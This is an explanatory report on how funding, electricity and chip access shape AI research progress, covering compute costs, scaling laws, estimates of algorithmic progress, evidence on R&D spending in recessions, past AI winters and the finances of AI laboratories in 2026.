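# How economic downturns and compute restrictions affect AI research progress

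## How do money, power and chips become AI research?

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers look for ways to make computers do tasks that otherwise require human thought, such as translating a text or proving a theorem. The leading systems today are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers train a network by running it on a large body of data and repeatedly adjusting the parameters to reduce its errors. This takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, and the computing power to do it, called compute, requires money for specialised chips and the electricity to run them.

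Money, power and chips can all run short. Investors may hold back in a recession, electricity may become expensive, and a government may ban chip sales to a rival country or limit the size of training runs. How much research then suffers depends on several things. Turning an idea into a profitable product often costs far more than finding it, and the people who could find the idea may not be the ones who can pay.

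### From money to chips

Laboratories that build frontier models, the most capable at a given date, pay for compute with revenue from customers and money from investors. OpenAI's revenue was $13.1 billion in 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*, the company then planned for $30 billion in revenue in 2026 and $32 billion in training spending, not counting the cost of serving users. It did not expect positive cash flow until 2030.

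Little of this money buys chips outright. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. The laboratories inside Google and Meta use their parent companies' chips, which they have to share with advertising systems and, at Google, with cloud customers.

The common unit for all this hardware is the H100, a 2022 Nvidia chip that can do about 1,000 TFLOP/s. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and a TFLOP/s is a trillion of them per second. Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, converts OpenAI's electricity figures into this unit in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). OpenAI disclosed capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later. The later figure is equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s, with a plausible range of 1.25 to 2.2 million.

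The amount of compute a gigawatt can support changes with each generation of chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), an H100 and its share of the surrounding equipment draw about 1,450 watts, so a gigawatt can run about 690,000 H100s. Nvidia's later GB200 draws about 2,090 watts but provides as much compute as 2.5 H100s, so the same gigawatt supports about 1.2 million H100-equivalents.

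TFLOP/s measure the hardware's maximum speed, while the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it performs. If a laboratory linked 10,000 H100s into a cluster to work on one job for 90 days, they would perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP at a third of their full speed, which chips never sustain in a real run. At $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost $43 million. Epoch AI put the final run of GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, between 1 and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the example is about that size. The largest runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A cluster of 1,000 chips could in theory match the example, but it would need two and a half years.

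### From chips to methods

Training compute, in the narrow sense, is the compute used to produce the final version of a model. Experimental compute is what researchers use to try out ideas, including failed runs. Inference means running a finished model to answer users or do tasks.

Researchers start with experiments because nobody can tell from theory alone which idea will work. They usually train a series of small models, each with more compute than the last, and record each one's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the data. They then fit a curve to these points, called a scaling law, which predicts the loss of a larger model before anyone pays to train it. A simple version is L = E + a/Cᵇ, where L is the loss, C is compute, E is the loss that no amount of compute removes, and a and b come from the fit. The returns diminish steeply. If b were 0.05, doubling the compute would cut the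 removable loss by only about 3.4%.

A better method lowers the curve of loss against compute. Researchers express the size of the improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, or compute multiplier, which is the factor by which compute would have to rise to match the benefit of the new method. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) describes how to calculate it: train a model with the new method, use the old method's curve to find how much compute the old method would need to reach the same loss, and divide that by the compute the new method used. In *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026), for example, a change to the usual language-model design reached a multiplier of 1.91 on a model of 60 million parameters, which saves nearly half the compute. This result held only with plenty of fresh training data, and when fresh data was scarce,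 the new design needed more compute than the old one.

Algorithmic progress is the accumulation of such gains, and effective compute is physical compute multiplied by them. Take a laboratory whose cluster can perform 10²⁴ FLOP in three months. Its researchers find a method that halves the compute needed for any given result, a compute-equivalent gain of 2. The laboratory also moves to a cluster three times larger, which performs 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the same three months. Its effective compute is now 2 × 3 = 6 times what it was, because a rival still using the old method would need 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to keep up. (The model is not six times better. With b at 0.05, about 9% of the removable error goes.)

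The multiplication assumes that the method helps as much on the large cluster as on the small one, but some methods help more at scale. If this one had a gain of 4 on the large cluster, effective compute would rise twelvefold, and the laboratory with the small cluster might never discover the larger gain.

### Where the compute goes

Final training runs account for a small part of research spending. Epoch AI estimated from press reports of documents shown to investors that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development (R&D) compute in 2024, and nearly $2 billion on inference. It then estimated the cost of the final run for each released model. For GPT-4.5, the largest, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for three to five and a half months. Its estimate for all the final runs together was roughly $500 million. The other nine-tenths of R&D compute spending went on experiments,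 on generating artificial training data and on models that OpenAI never released.

That estimate covered one company in one year and was pieced together from projections. Better evidence came when two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, published their accounts to list on the Hong Kong stock exchange. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) put final runs at 22.6% of that spending for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, against 9.6% for OpenAI. Final runs' share of the computing operations is probably higher, because experiments leave chips idle more often. Still, final runs took a minority of the spending both at a company that spent $5 billion and at one that spent $141 million.

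How companies split their spending between experiments and final training runs affects who can afford research. If most of the money goes to finding out what works, a follower that already knows can avoid much of that spending. Denain and Wu therefore expected followers to put a larger share into final runs. MiniMax fits this expectation and Z.ai does not, but three companies are too few to settle much.

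Serving customers also competes with research for compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about equally between R&D and inference. It estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference that year, though it calls these figures somewhat speculative. No comparable breakdown is public for 2026. Sacra puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure bill at $9.9 billion for the third quarter alone, but does not separate research from serving customers. When more people than expected used ChatGPT in 2025, OpenAI had to buy extra capacity at short notice and at high prices, and its inference bill quadrupled. Z.ai, by contrast, spent $183 million on R&D compute and $9 million on inference in the first half of 2025 but had only $27 million of revenue, so its research depended almost entirely on investors.

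The five largest American frontier laboratories (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's laboratory and SpaceXAI) probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which puts OpenAI's share at 10 to 15%. Epoch AI's central estimates add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents for the five at the end of 2025, when about 12 to 16 million were in operation worldwide, depending on how long new chips wait for installation. Much of the rest is used to recommend videos and advertisements, or by smaller developers and other sciences.

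A leading laboratory can increase its compute faster than chip production grows by outbidding other users, as happened in the shortage of 2026, but only for a while. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two laboratories together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own each year while the world total triples. Within five years they hold about 80%, and after that their compute can grow only as fast as chip production.

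### How fast methods improve

*The Closing Window* (2026) gives estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from about 3 to 60 times a year. A rate of 3 means that a developer needs a third as much compute as a year earlier to get the same result. A good part of the gap between estimates comes from people measuring different things, and the gap is too wide to attribute to noise.

The low figure is from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* summarises. They fitted a statistical model to language models from 2012 to 2023. They looked only at pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and left out post-training, when developers teach it to follow instructions or reason step by step. Even with this narrow scope, their 95% interval ran from 1.5 to 64.

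The high figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025). For each of twelve levels on an index of benchmark scores, Scher found the models that had reached that level with less compute than any before them. The slope of a line through those models gives a yearly rate of progress. The twelve rates ranged from 2× to about 30,000×. Their median was 16×, and an average with hand-chosen weights was 57×, which Scher rounded to 60×. He expected a lower rate for the following year, about 20×, with an 80% range from 2× to 200×.

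Scher measured catching up, which is how quickly the compute needed to reach a capability falls once somebody has reached it. This differs from progress at the frontier, which is how much better the best models would become through better methods if compute stayed the same. Catching up should be faster because followers, unlike a laboratory with nobody ahead of it, know that the goal is reachable, pick up hints of how to reach it, and can train small models on the output of large ones.

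The estimate also depends on the starting point, because if the first model to reach some level was inefficient, later models look better by comparison. A critic who commented on Scher's post thought that two such models, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, accounted for the whole result. When Scher recalculated without them, the average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The critic withdrew that objection, but not the complaint that the method is unreliable because its results vary so widely. Yet the critic's own forecast for the next year implied a thirteenfold fall. A catch-up rate above ten therefore looks fairly solid, but the figure of 60 depends on one way of averaging.

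The frontier rate is harder to estimate because nobody can observe it. Researchers would need to know how well a model built with 2020 methods would perform if trained on today's clusters. They rely on assumptions instead, and these greatly affect the estimates. The model of Ho and colleagues assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any one date, which is plainly false, and the economist Parker Whitfill has argued that without this assumption the growth rate could be as much as nine times slower. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of the measured progress may have come from growing compute rather than new ideas, because a few methods give larger gains in larger training runs.

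Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews most of these estimates and gives an estimate of about 10 times a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. Better training data accounts for part of that. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that the price of using a model at a fixed level of ability falls by 9 to 900 times a year. These price falls are a poor guide to the gains from better algorithms and data because they also reflect cheaper hardware, pricing decisions and spending more on training to save on inference.

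The estimate used for how fast methods improve matters when compute is scarce. The compute behind the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If methods improve threefold a year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. If physical compute then stopped growing, progress would continue at about 40% of its previous pace, measured in doublings of effective compute. If methods improve tenfold a year, it would continue at about 59%. Both estimates assume that researchers would keep finding new methods just as fast without additional compute to test them on, which is doubtful.

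### Money, electricity and access

A shortage can begin at different points in the chain. A shortage of money affects everything at once, wages as well as chips, and can come from investors or customers. It doesn't destroy existing chips, which somebody else may rent more cheaply, so a financial shock can move compute from one laboratory to another without reducing the total. Long contracts complicate this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, estimates that Anthropic had roughly $800 billion of compute commitments in October 2026 and $131 billion in hand. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that its customers can leave at any time. If they did, the company would for a time have spare chips for experiments but would find it increasingly hard to pay for them.

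High electricity prices and a physical lack of electricity affect AI research differently. A rich laboratory can absorb higher prices. But without a grid connection to power them, chips sit unused however much their owner is willing to pay. The remedy is more power or chips that do more with each watt.

When access is denied, a laboratory may have the money and the power but cannot get the hardware or is not allowed to use it. Export bans have this effect, and so would a compute cap, which is a legal limit on the operations or hardware an actor may use. A laboratory that loses an auction for scarce chips ends up in much the same position. In these cases, the total number of chips matters less than how many can work together. Ten separate clusters of 1,000 chips can run as many small experiments as one cluster of 10,000, but they cannot do the 90-day run described above unless someone finds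 a way to train one model across all ten.

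## Do recessions cut research spending?

When an economy shrinks, companies sell less, banks lend more cautiously and investors hold on to their money. Research looks easy to cut because most of its returns are years away. An old economic theory predicts that research spending will rise instead, and the reasons this prediction mostly fails help show which research suffers when money is short. Nearly all the evidence concerns R&D in general, and most of it predates the spending on AI chips.

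### The case for research in bad times

The economist Joseph Schumpeter argued in 1939 that innovation should cluster in downturns. Later economists restated his idea in terms of opportunity cost, which is what a firm gives up by using its resources one way instead of another. A factory with a full order book loses sales if it moves workers from production to developing a better product. In a slump it has fewer sales to lose, so the same research costs it less.

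This only works if people can move between production and research. A chemist may not be much use on a production line, but Barlevy (2004) points out in *On the Timing of Innovation in Stochastic Schumpeterian Growth Models* that support staff receive about 40% of the wages in American R&D. Ideas must also be no harder to find in a slump, which seems to be true. The economist Zvi Griliches concluded that a given research effort yields about as many patents in bad years as in good ones.

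As the theory predicts, firms tend to retrain staff, reorganise and replace old machines when demand is weak, but they usually don't use these periods for extra R&D.

### What happens to spending

Economists call spending procyclical if it rises in booms and falls in recessions, and countercyclical if it does the reverse. In *Why Don't Recessions Encourage More R&D Spending?*, Barlevy (2005) compared private R&D in the United States with the dates of recessions from 1954 to 2002. He measured R&D by both inflation-adjusted spending and the number of scientists and engineers at work, since spending can rise just because research gets more expensive. Growth in at least one of these measures slowed in every recession except in the early 1980s, when R&D kept growing as before. Later slowdowns coincided less closely with recessions. Spending growth fell only after the 1991 recession had ended,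 and growth in research jobs had been slowing for several years before the 2001 recession.

In *The Symmetry and Cyclicality of R&D Spending in Advanced Economies*, Sedgley, Burger and Tan (2018) studied 22 rich countries between 1982 and 2011. When growth in gross domestic product (GDP) was one percentage point lower, growth in business R&D spending was also about one point lower. But business R&D spending grew by about 5% a year on average, twice as fast as GDP, so a mild recession would usually slow its growth rather than cause spending to fall.

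### Firms that cannot borrow

One explanation is that firms would like to do more research in a slump but can't pay for it. Their profits are down, so they need to borrow more just as lenders become cautious. Aghion, Askenazy and colleagues (2008), in *Credit constraints and the cyclicality of R&D investment*, built a small model of this and tested it on about 13,000 French firms.

In the model, a firm divides its investment between equipment, which pays off at once, and research, which may pay off in the next period. It buys equipment in proportion to current sales conditions, a, and does research in proportion to the conditions it expects next period, E. Suppose a is 1.2 in a boom and 0.8 in a slump, and there is a 75% chance that the next period will be like this one. Then E is 0.75 × 1.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 1.1 in a boom and 0.9 in a slump. When a boom turns into a slump, a firm that can borrow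 freely cuts equipment by a third but research by only 18%. If both kinds of investment cost the same, research's share of the total rises from 48% to 53%. A firm that can't borrow and has to limit research to what it currently earns cuts research by about a third, and the share falls to 44%.

In this model, the amount of research falls during a recession even with unlimited credit, and only its share of investment rises.

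Aghion and colleagues used a French banking rule to identify firms that were short of credit. Since 1992, banks have had to report within four business days any firm that fails to pay a supplier, and other banks can look up the past 12 months of these reports. Firms with a reported payment incident were less likely to get a new loan the next year, and their loans were smaller. About 7% of the firms had at least one incident in any given year. The median firm had 32 employees.

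Among firms without a recent incident, a 10% drop in sales was associated with a rise of about 0.2 percentage points in research's share of investment, which is not trivial given that the average share was only 5%. Among firms with a recent incident, the same drop cut the share by about 0.25 points. Large increases in sales brought no matching gain, so these firms did not make up the loss in good years.

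The published version, *Credit Constraints and the Cyclicality of R&D Investment* (Aghion, Askenazy and colleagues, 2012), summarises the result for 1994 to 2004 more boldly: R&D investment is countercyclical in firms without credit constraints and becomes procyclical as credit tightens. The working paper gives weaker support for the first claim. In its results, the amount of R&D investment rose and fell with sales in both groups, though more strongly in firms with a payment incident. A stricter test used changes in sales that came from exchange rates and foreign demand, which a firm can't influence. In that test, firms with good credit no longer showed a clear shift towards research in bad times, but the damage to firms without credit remained. The figures also cover only the part of R&D that firms may book as an investment, so they leave out much of researchers' pay, which is steadier.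 The study is good evidence that a lack of credit makes a downturn worse for research, but much weaker evidence that firms with plenty of credit do more research in a slump.

### Firms that can pay but don't

Tight credit can't fully explain the cuts, because rich firms cut back too. Barlevy looked separately at American companies with at least $50 million in cash or $150 million in net worth, in 1996 prices. Their R&D growth dipped more clearly in recessions than national R&D growth did, and it fell even in the early 1980s, when national growth held up. Large companies, those with at least 5,000 employees, also accounted for 81% of the R&D that American industry paid for and carried out between 1957 and 1998. And firms still manage to pay for retraining and new machinery in slumps.

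Barlevy's own explanation is that rivals can study a firm's discovery, especially if a patent describes it in detail, and build something better. The inventor therefore earns most of its profit early. An idea is worth less to the firm if those early years fall in a recession, so the firm will want them to fall in a boom, even if the research would have been cheaper in a recession.

One objection is that a firm could do the research in a slump and launch the product in a boom, and other economists have built models in which firms do this. Barlevy replies that real firms don't seem to wait, since patents follow research spending with little delay. But his argument requires large swings in profits. In the standard version of his model, firms have some incentive to favour booms for research but still do more of it in slumps. They do more in booms only when he adds fixed costs, which make profits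 as volatile as they are in reality.

Attempts to decide between the two explanations have given mixed results. Fabrizio and Tsolmon (2014) seemed to confirm Barlevy's, finding that R&D was more procyclical in industries where products become obsolete quickly and patents protect inventors poorly. However, they had entered a zero wherever a firm's R&D figure was missing, which created large jumps in the data. *The cyclicality of R&D investment revisited* (van Ophem, Giersbergen and colleagues, 2019) handled the gaps more carefully. It still found that R&D was procyclical, but obsolescence and patent protection no longer made a difference, while dependence on outside finance did.

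Country-level data fit Barlevy's account better. Sedgley and colleagues found that R&D moved with GDP even after controlling for the supply of credit, and that it responded about as strongly to good years as to bad ones, unlike R&D at the French firms. A fall in credit made bad years worse when the sample included the 2008 financial crisis, but not when it covered only the years before 2007.

Both explanations are probably partly right. Credit matters a great deal to small firms and in a banking crisis. It is well established that rich firms also cut back, but nobody has firmly shown why. The explanation affects what a government should do. Barlevy doubts that easier borrowing would change much and suggests subsidising research during recessions, though he warns that some firms might take the subsidy and do little in return. Aghion and colleagues expect lower interest rates and larger deficits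 in downturns to help, at least for firms that are short of credit.

### The crisis of 2008

Business R&D in the United States fell by 5.4% in 2009, after growing by an average of 3.9% a year. Sedgley and colleagues' model predicts a drop of about this size. Roughly half of the predicted drop comes from the fall in output and half from the combination of falling output and tight credit.

In *Macroeconomic Shocks and Corporate R&D*, Burger, Sedgley and Tan (2016) estimated the lasting damage to American R&D from the shocks of 2008 and 2009. They used data from 19 countries to model how R&D usually responds to sudden changes in output and credit, then applied the model to the American shocks. They estimated that R&D in 2011 was $26 billion, or about 10%, lower than if it had kept growing at 3.9% a year.

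This figure comes from a simulation, although actual spending stayed close to it until 2010 and then dipped further. The gap is permanent in the model because nothing in the model pulls spending back to its old trend after a shock. The data end in 2011, too early to show whether the actual gap lasted. The shock that produced the gap was also very large. Over a ten-year horizon, changes in output and credit together account for only about 8% of the variation in R&D growth in these countries, so ordinary recessions explain little of that variation.

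### Public money

Governments generally don't raise research spending to make up for cuts by firms. Pellens and colleagues have studied this twice, using data from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. In *Public Investment in R&D in Reaction to Economic Crises*, Pellens, Peters and colleagues (2018) estimated that a 1% increase in GDP raises public R&D budgets by 0.15 to 0.2% the following year. *Public R&D investment in economic crises* (Pellens, Peters and colleagues, 2024) covers 29 countries from 1995 to 2019 and looks at growth in the same year. The effect was larger, with one extra percentage point of GDP growth associated with 0.34% higher budgets and 0.45% higher actual government-financed spending.

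These averages combine normal times, when public research spending grows with the economy, and recessions, when it tends to stay flat. Governments can't easily dismiss university researchers, and many programmes run for several years. In the countries that rank highest for innovation, public research spending even rises in recessions. A 3% fall in GDP there is associated with government-financed R&D growing about 1.4 percentage points faster. Pellens and colleagues took their ranking from 2020, after the period they studied, so some countries may have ranked high partly because they had kept spending.

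The cuts can also come late. Public R&D budgets grew by 8.3% on average in 2008, as governments tried to counter the crisis. From 2010 growth slowed sharply, and in some years budgets shrank. Germany expanded its programmes, while Spain and Greece made severe cuts. Over the whole business cycle, public funding for universities and government laboratories has risen and fallen with GDP, but public funding for research inside companies has stayed fairly steady.

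### Fewer risky ideas

Total spending is a poor guide to what kind of research gets funded. A recession might remove the weakest projects and leave the best, and research would then suffer less than the drop in spending suggests. People in the start-up world often say that recessions produce better companies.

Start-ups that depend on venture capital seem to innovate less in recessions, compared with other firms. Venture capital funds buy shares in young companies, most of which fail, in the hope that a few will become very valuable. In *How Resilient is Venture-Backed Innovation?*, Howell, Lerner and colleagues (2020) matched these investments to 2.68 million American patents from 1976 to 2017. Venture-backed companies produce unusually important patents, with 22% among the most-cited tenth. In recessions, these companies apply for fewer patents relative to other firms in the same field.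 The quality of their patents also falls, as later inventors cite them less and the patents draw on a narrower range of fields and have weaker links to basic science.

Nearly all of this decline comes from the youngest companies. The number of early-stage deals falls by about 30% in recessions, while later-stage deals hardly change. Howell and colleagues found that funds choose less inventive companies that will soon be able to cover their own costs. They found little sign that funds push the companies they already own towards safer work.

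The funds do this even when they still have money. In a recession their existing companies need more support, and it becomes harder to raise money from the pension funds and other institutions that supply their capital. A start-up also needs several rounds of funding, often from different investors. In a model by Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, which Howell and colleagues describe, a fund may turn down a healthy company only because it expects that nobody else will fund the next round. This risk is greatest for highly innovative companies. In an earlier study, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf found that start-ups first funded in busy markets went bankrupt more often, but those that went public were worth more and held more patents. When money is easy to raise, investors seem to fund more companies that fail and also more that become unusually successful.

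If deals fell in recessions because good opportunities were scarcer, they should fall most in the industries that a recession hurts most. Howell and colleagues found surprisingly little difference between industries. In the sudden recession of 2020, early-stage deals fell by 34% after the start of March, and the fall in each sector had no meaningful relation to how its shares did on the stock market. This suggests that deals fell because less money was available, though it doesn't rule out other causes.

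Independent invention also declined during the Great Depression, according to work by Babina, Bernstein and Mezzanotti that Howell and colleagues cite. Another study they cite found that inventors with financial trouble at home are less likely to take on risky projects. Large companies may behave differently. Manso, Balsmeier and Fleming found that during recessions, publicly listed firms shift from work that brings quick profits towards more exploratory work. So a recession can make research more cautious in start-ups and more exploratory in established companies, even while total spending falls.

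### Which firms are most exposed

Dependence on outside finance is the best-supported warning sign. Aghion and colleagues split their French firms into two groups by how much their industries rely on outside finance, using American data. A payment incident made research more procyclical only in the more dependent half, although incidents were equally common in both. This also makes it less likely that the firms with payment incidents were just badly run, because bad management should do as much harm in either half.

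Firms with little to pledge as security are also at risk. If a borrower fails to pay, a bank can seize a building or a machine, but it can do little with unfinished research. Aghion and colleagues found that a payment incident had a strong effect only on firms in industries that own little property or equipment. Credit standing also mattered in the United States, where R&D was more procyclical during the 2008–2009 recession in high-tech firms without a bond rating, the formal grade that helps a company borrow from investors.

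The third risk is a payoff far in the future, because the firm has to survive until then. In the French model, research earns nothing until the next period, and a bad year can use up the firm's money before that. The venture capital evidence fits this, since companies in their first rounds of funding, still years from profit, lose funding in recessions, while those close to profit mostly keep it. The early-stage companies also often have no sales and few assets, so they can't postpone research to a better year as a large company can. Many never get their first investment, so their research never begins and doesn't appear in the figures for R&D cuts.

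## What have downturns done to AI research, and what would one do now?

An "AI winter" is a period when funding for AI research collapses and interest fades. The usual dates are 1974 to 1980 and 1987 to 2000. In January 2023, MIT Technology Review gave a common explanation, that economic downturns had cut off funding. In the same article, the computer scientist Peter Stone said instead that the most popular techniques of the day had stopped making progress and the government agencies funding them gave up.

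The timing of the cuts and the reasons funders gave for them help to decide between these explanations. If recessions caused the winters, we would expect funders to have made cuts during or soon after a recession and blamed their budgets. If disappointment caused the winters, we would expect funders to have blamed poor results, regardless of the state of the economy.

### The cuts of the 1970s

The first large cut to AI research funding came during an economic boom. By 1966 the American government had spent about $20 million on machine translation, mainly hoping to read Russian. A committee of seven scientists then concluded that machines were slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translators, and most of the funding ended. The next American recession didn't start until December 1969.

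DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, gave AI laboratories millions of dollars in the 1960s and let them choose what to work on. In 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which required the agency to fund only research with a direct military purpose. DARPA moved its money to projects with a definite goal, such as autonomous tanks, and by 1974 researchers struggled to find funding for open-ended AI projects.

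Poor results did further damage. DARPA was paying Carnegie Mellon University about $3 million a year for work on speech recognition, and hoped for a system that could take spoken orders from a pilot. The system understood English only if the speaker put the words in a particular order, and DARPA ended the contract in the mid-1970s. The researcher Hans Moravec later blamed his colleagues' exaggeration, saying they felt unable to promise less in a new proposal than in the last one, so their promises kept growing.

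In Britain, the Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill to review AI research in 1972. He finished that July, more than a year before the oil crisis. Lighthill argued that many AI methods worked only on toy problems, because the number of possibilities to search explodes as a problem gets bigger. The government then ended its support for AI at most universities. Research continued at Edinburgh, Essex and Sussex, but large-scale funding returned only in 1983.

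The recession of 1973 to 1975 started after most of the decisions that damaged AI research. It may have made funders less patient, and it can't have helped researchers looking for replacement money. But critics complained that the research wasn't useful and that promises had been broken.

The historian Thomas Haigh doubts that there was an AI winter in the 1970s. SIGART, the main American society for AI researchers, had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978 it had 3,500. Joining a society costs little, so these figures don't show what happened to research budgets, but they suggest that the cuts hit a few large laboratories while the field as a whole kept growing through a recession.

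### The collapse of 1987

The AI industry collapsed in the middle of an American economic expansion that lasted from the end of 1982 to mid-1990. The industry's main product was the expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human specialists. One of these programs saved the computer maker Digital Equipment an estimated $40 million over six years. By 1985 companies around the world were spending more than $1 billion on AI.

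Many expert systems ran on Lisp machines, expensive computers designed for the programming language Lisp. In 1987 the market for these machines collapsed because ordinary workstations from companies such as Sun had become good enough to replace them. An industry worth half a billion dollars disappeared in about a year. The stock market also crashed that October, but no recession followed. Expert systems lasted a little longer. They were hard to update and made absurd mistakes on unusual cases, and by the early 1990s even the successful ones cost too much to maintain.

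Government funding for AI also fell. DARPA had started the Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983, in response to a Japanese programme, and two years later it was funding 92 projects at 60 institutions. In 1987 Jack Schwartz took over the office in charge of it. He dismissed expert systems as "clever programming" and cut AI funding severely, because he wanted to concentrate on whatever technology looked most promising. The initiative ran until 1993 and spent about $1 billion, so DARPA still had money for computing but had decided that AI was a poor use of it. Japan's programme, with a budget of $850 million, ended in 1992 without reaching its main goals.

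The American recession of 1990 to 1991 came too late to explain any of this except perhaps the length of the winter.

Much of the research survived. One project that Schwartz spared, a planning tool for military transport, reportedly saved billions of dollars in the Gulf War of 1991. Work continued on neural networks, which had become popular again in the mid-1980s, although computers were still too slow to make them very useful. Speech recognition became a $4 billion market by 2001, partly through methods from the Carnegie Mellon team that DARPA had stopped funding. Many researchers stopped calling their work AI and applied for money under names such as "machine learning". They also benefited from the end of the Lisp machine, because they could now run the same programs on cheaper computers.

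### Three shocks without a winter

AI companies had little business left to lose when the internet bubble burst in 2000 and 2001. Few companies called their products AI, and investors distrusted those that did. Corporate laboratories were more exposed to the downturn. Bell Labs, which had employed neural-network pioneers such as Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, lost resources as managers pressed for quicker returns, but this decline had begun long before the recession.

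The 2008 crisis was a much harder test, because business R&D as a whole shrank. Few companies or agencies tracked AI spending separately then, so nobody can say with confidence how much AI lost, but there is little sign of an AI winter. In 2009 researchers published ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs on which neural networks would make their breakthrough three years later, and others were starting to train networks on chips made for video games. The American government also gave its National Science Foundation an extra $3 billion that year as part of its economic stimulus.

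In 2022 interest rates rose, technology shares fell, and many economists predicted an American recession that did not happen. Alphabet announced 12,000 layoffs, and Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Twitter also cut staff, including entire AI teams. Yet in January 2023 Microsoft announced 10,000 layoffs and a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI within a week of each other. ChatGPT had come out two months earlier, and Google's managers treated it as an emergency for their search business.

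Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, told MIT Technology Review that he expected less money for long-term research and more pressure to put results into products, but not a full AI winter. Venture capital funds behave similarly in recessions, passing over the most inventive young companies.

Neither AI winter began with a recession, and no winter followed three later shocks. Five episodes can't prove much, especially since AI was a small field funded mostly by government grants during the first two. But disappointment with AI explains them better than the business cycle does. Recessions seem to have more effect on which projects survive. AI funding now comes mainly from companies and investors, and if they became as disappointed as DARPA once did, they could cause a recession themselves.

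### Who pays for AI in late 2026

By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed to more than $3 trillion of future spending, according to a Bloomberg count that The Next Web reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). The total covers data centres, equipment, energy, leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. The building has already pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more on running costs and investment than their businesses bring in. They could reverse this by building less, and their advertising businesses could still pay for a smaller research programme.

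Anthropic is more vulnerable. In the third quarter of 2026 it had revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of only $567 million, according to the securities filing described in Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Most of its $23.3 billion net loss was an accounting charge. Customers therefore nearly cover its current costs, and its stock market listing in November raised about $81 billion. But it has future commitments of about $895 billion, equal to 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, and can meet them only if it keeps growing fast or finding investors.

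OpenAI already depends on outside money. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) that the company had $10 billion in revenue in the same quarter and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. That is about $2.09 of costs for every dollar of revenue.

Many of the firms that build and rent out data centres borrow heavily. *Progress and peril* (2026), the annual survey by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank owned by central banks, describes how closely these firms, chip makers, AI laboratories and large technology companies depend on each other. A chip maker may buy shares in a laboratory or a data-centre firm, which then commits to buying chips or computing power for several years. Large cloud companies also lease data centres on long contracts with exit clauses. If they leave early, the builder is left with the debt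 and an empty building. Private lending funds have quadrupled their loans to AI and other information technology firms in five years, to about 15% of their portfolios.

How a company raised its money affects how far the losses spread if it fails. *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S.*, written in early 2026 at the Economic Policy Institute (EPI), an American think tank, compares the last two busts. Internet companies had raised money mostly by selling shares, so when they failed in 2001, the losses fell largely on their shareholders. Mortgages had financed the housing boom, so when borrowers stopped paying in 2008, losses spread from one lender to the next. EPI saw little fragile debt in AI at the time, because companies were paying for most of the construction out of profits. By June, though, the Bank for International Settlements was warning that investment had outgrown cash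 flow at the largest cloud companies and that some had begun to borrow.

The BIS suggests that well-informed companies risk building too much because each expects only a few winners and doesn't want to be left out. In the simplest textbook model of such a contest, a firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. Two equal firms competing for a prize worth 100 would spend 25 each, leaving a joint gain of 50. Five would spend 16 each, or 80 in total. If the prize then turned out to be worth only 70, the five would together lose 10, although each had made a reasonable bet.

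### What the official scenarios assume

The International Monetary Fund published three scenarios for AI with its October 2026 forecasts. In the most hopeful scenario, according to a summary by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *全球豪赌AI，国际货币基金组织推演三种结局* (2026), AI raises productivity quickly, and growth is strong with little inflation. In another, AI works as promised but chip makers and other suppliers can't keep up, so prices and interest rates rise before the benefits arrive.

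In the IMF's bust scenario, AI falls short of expectations, or the companies selling it earn far less than investors had hoped. American investment and Asian exports then fall, share prices plunge and the dollar weakens. The IMF did not say which scenario it considered most likely, and stressed that none was a forecast.

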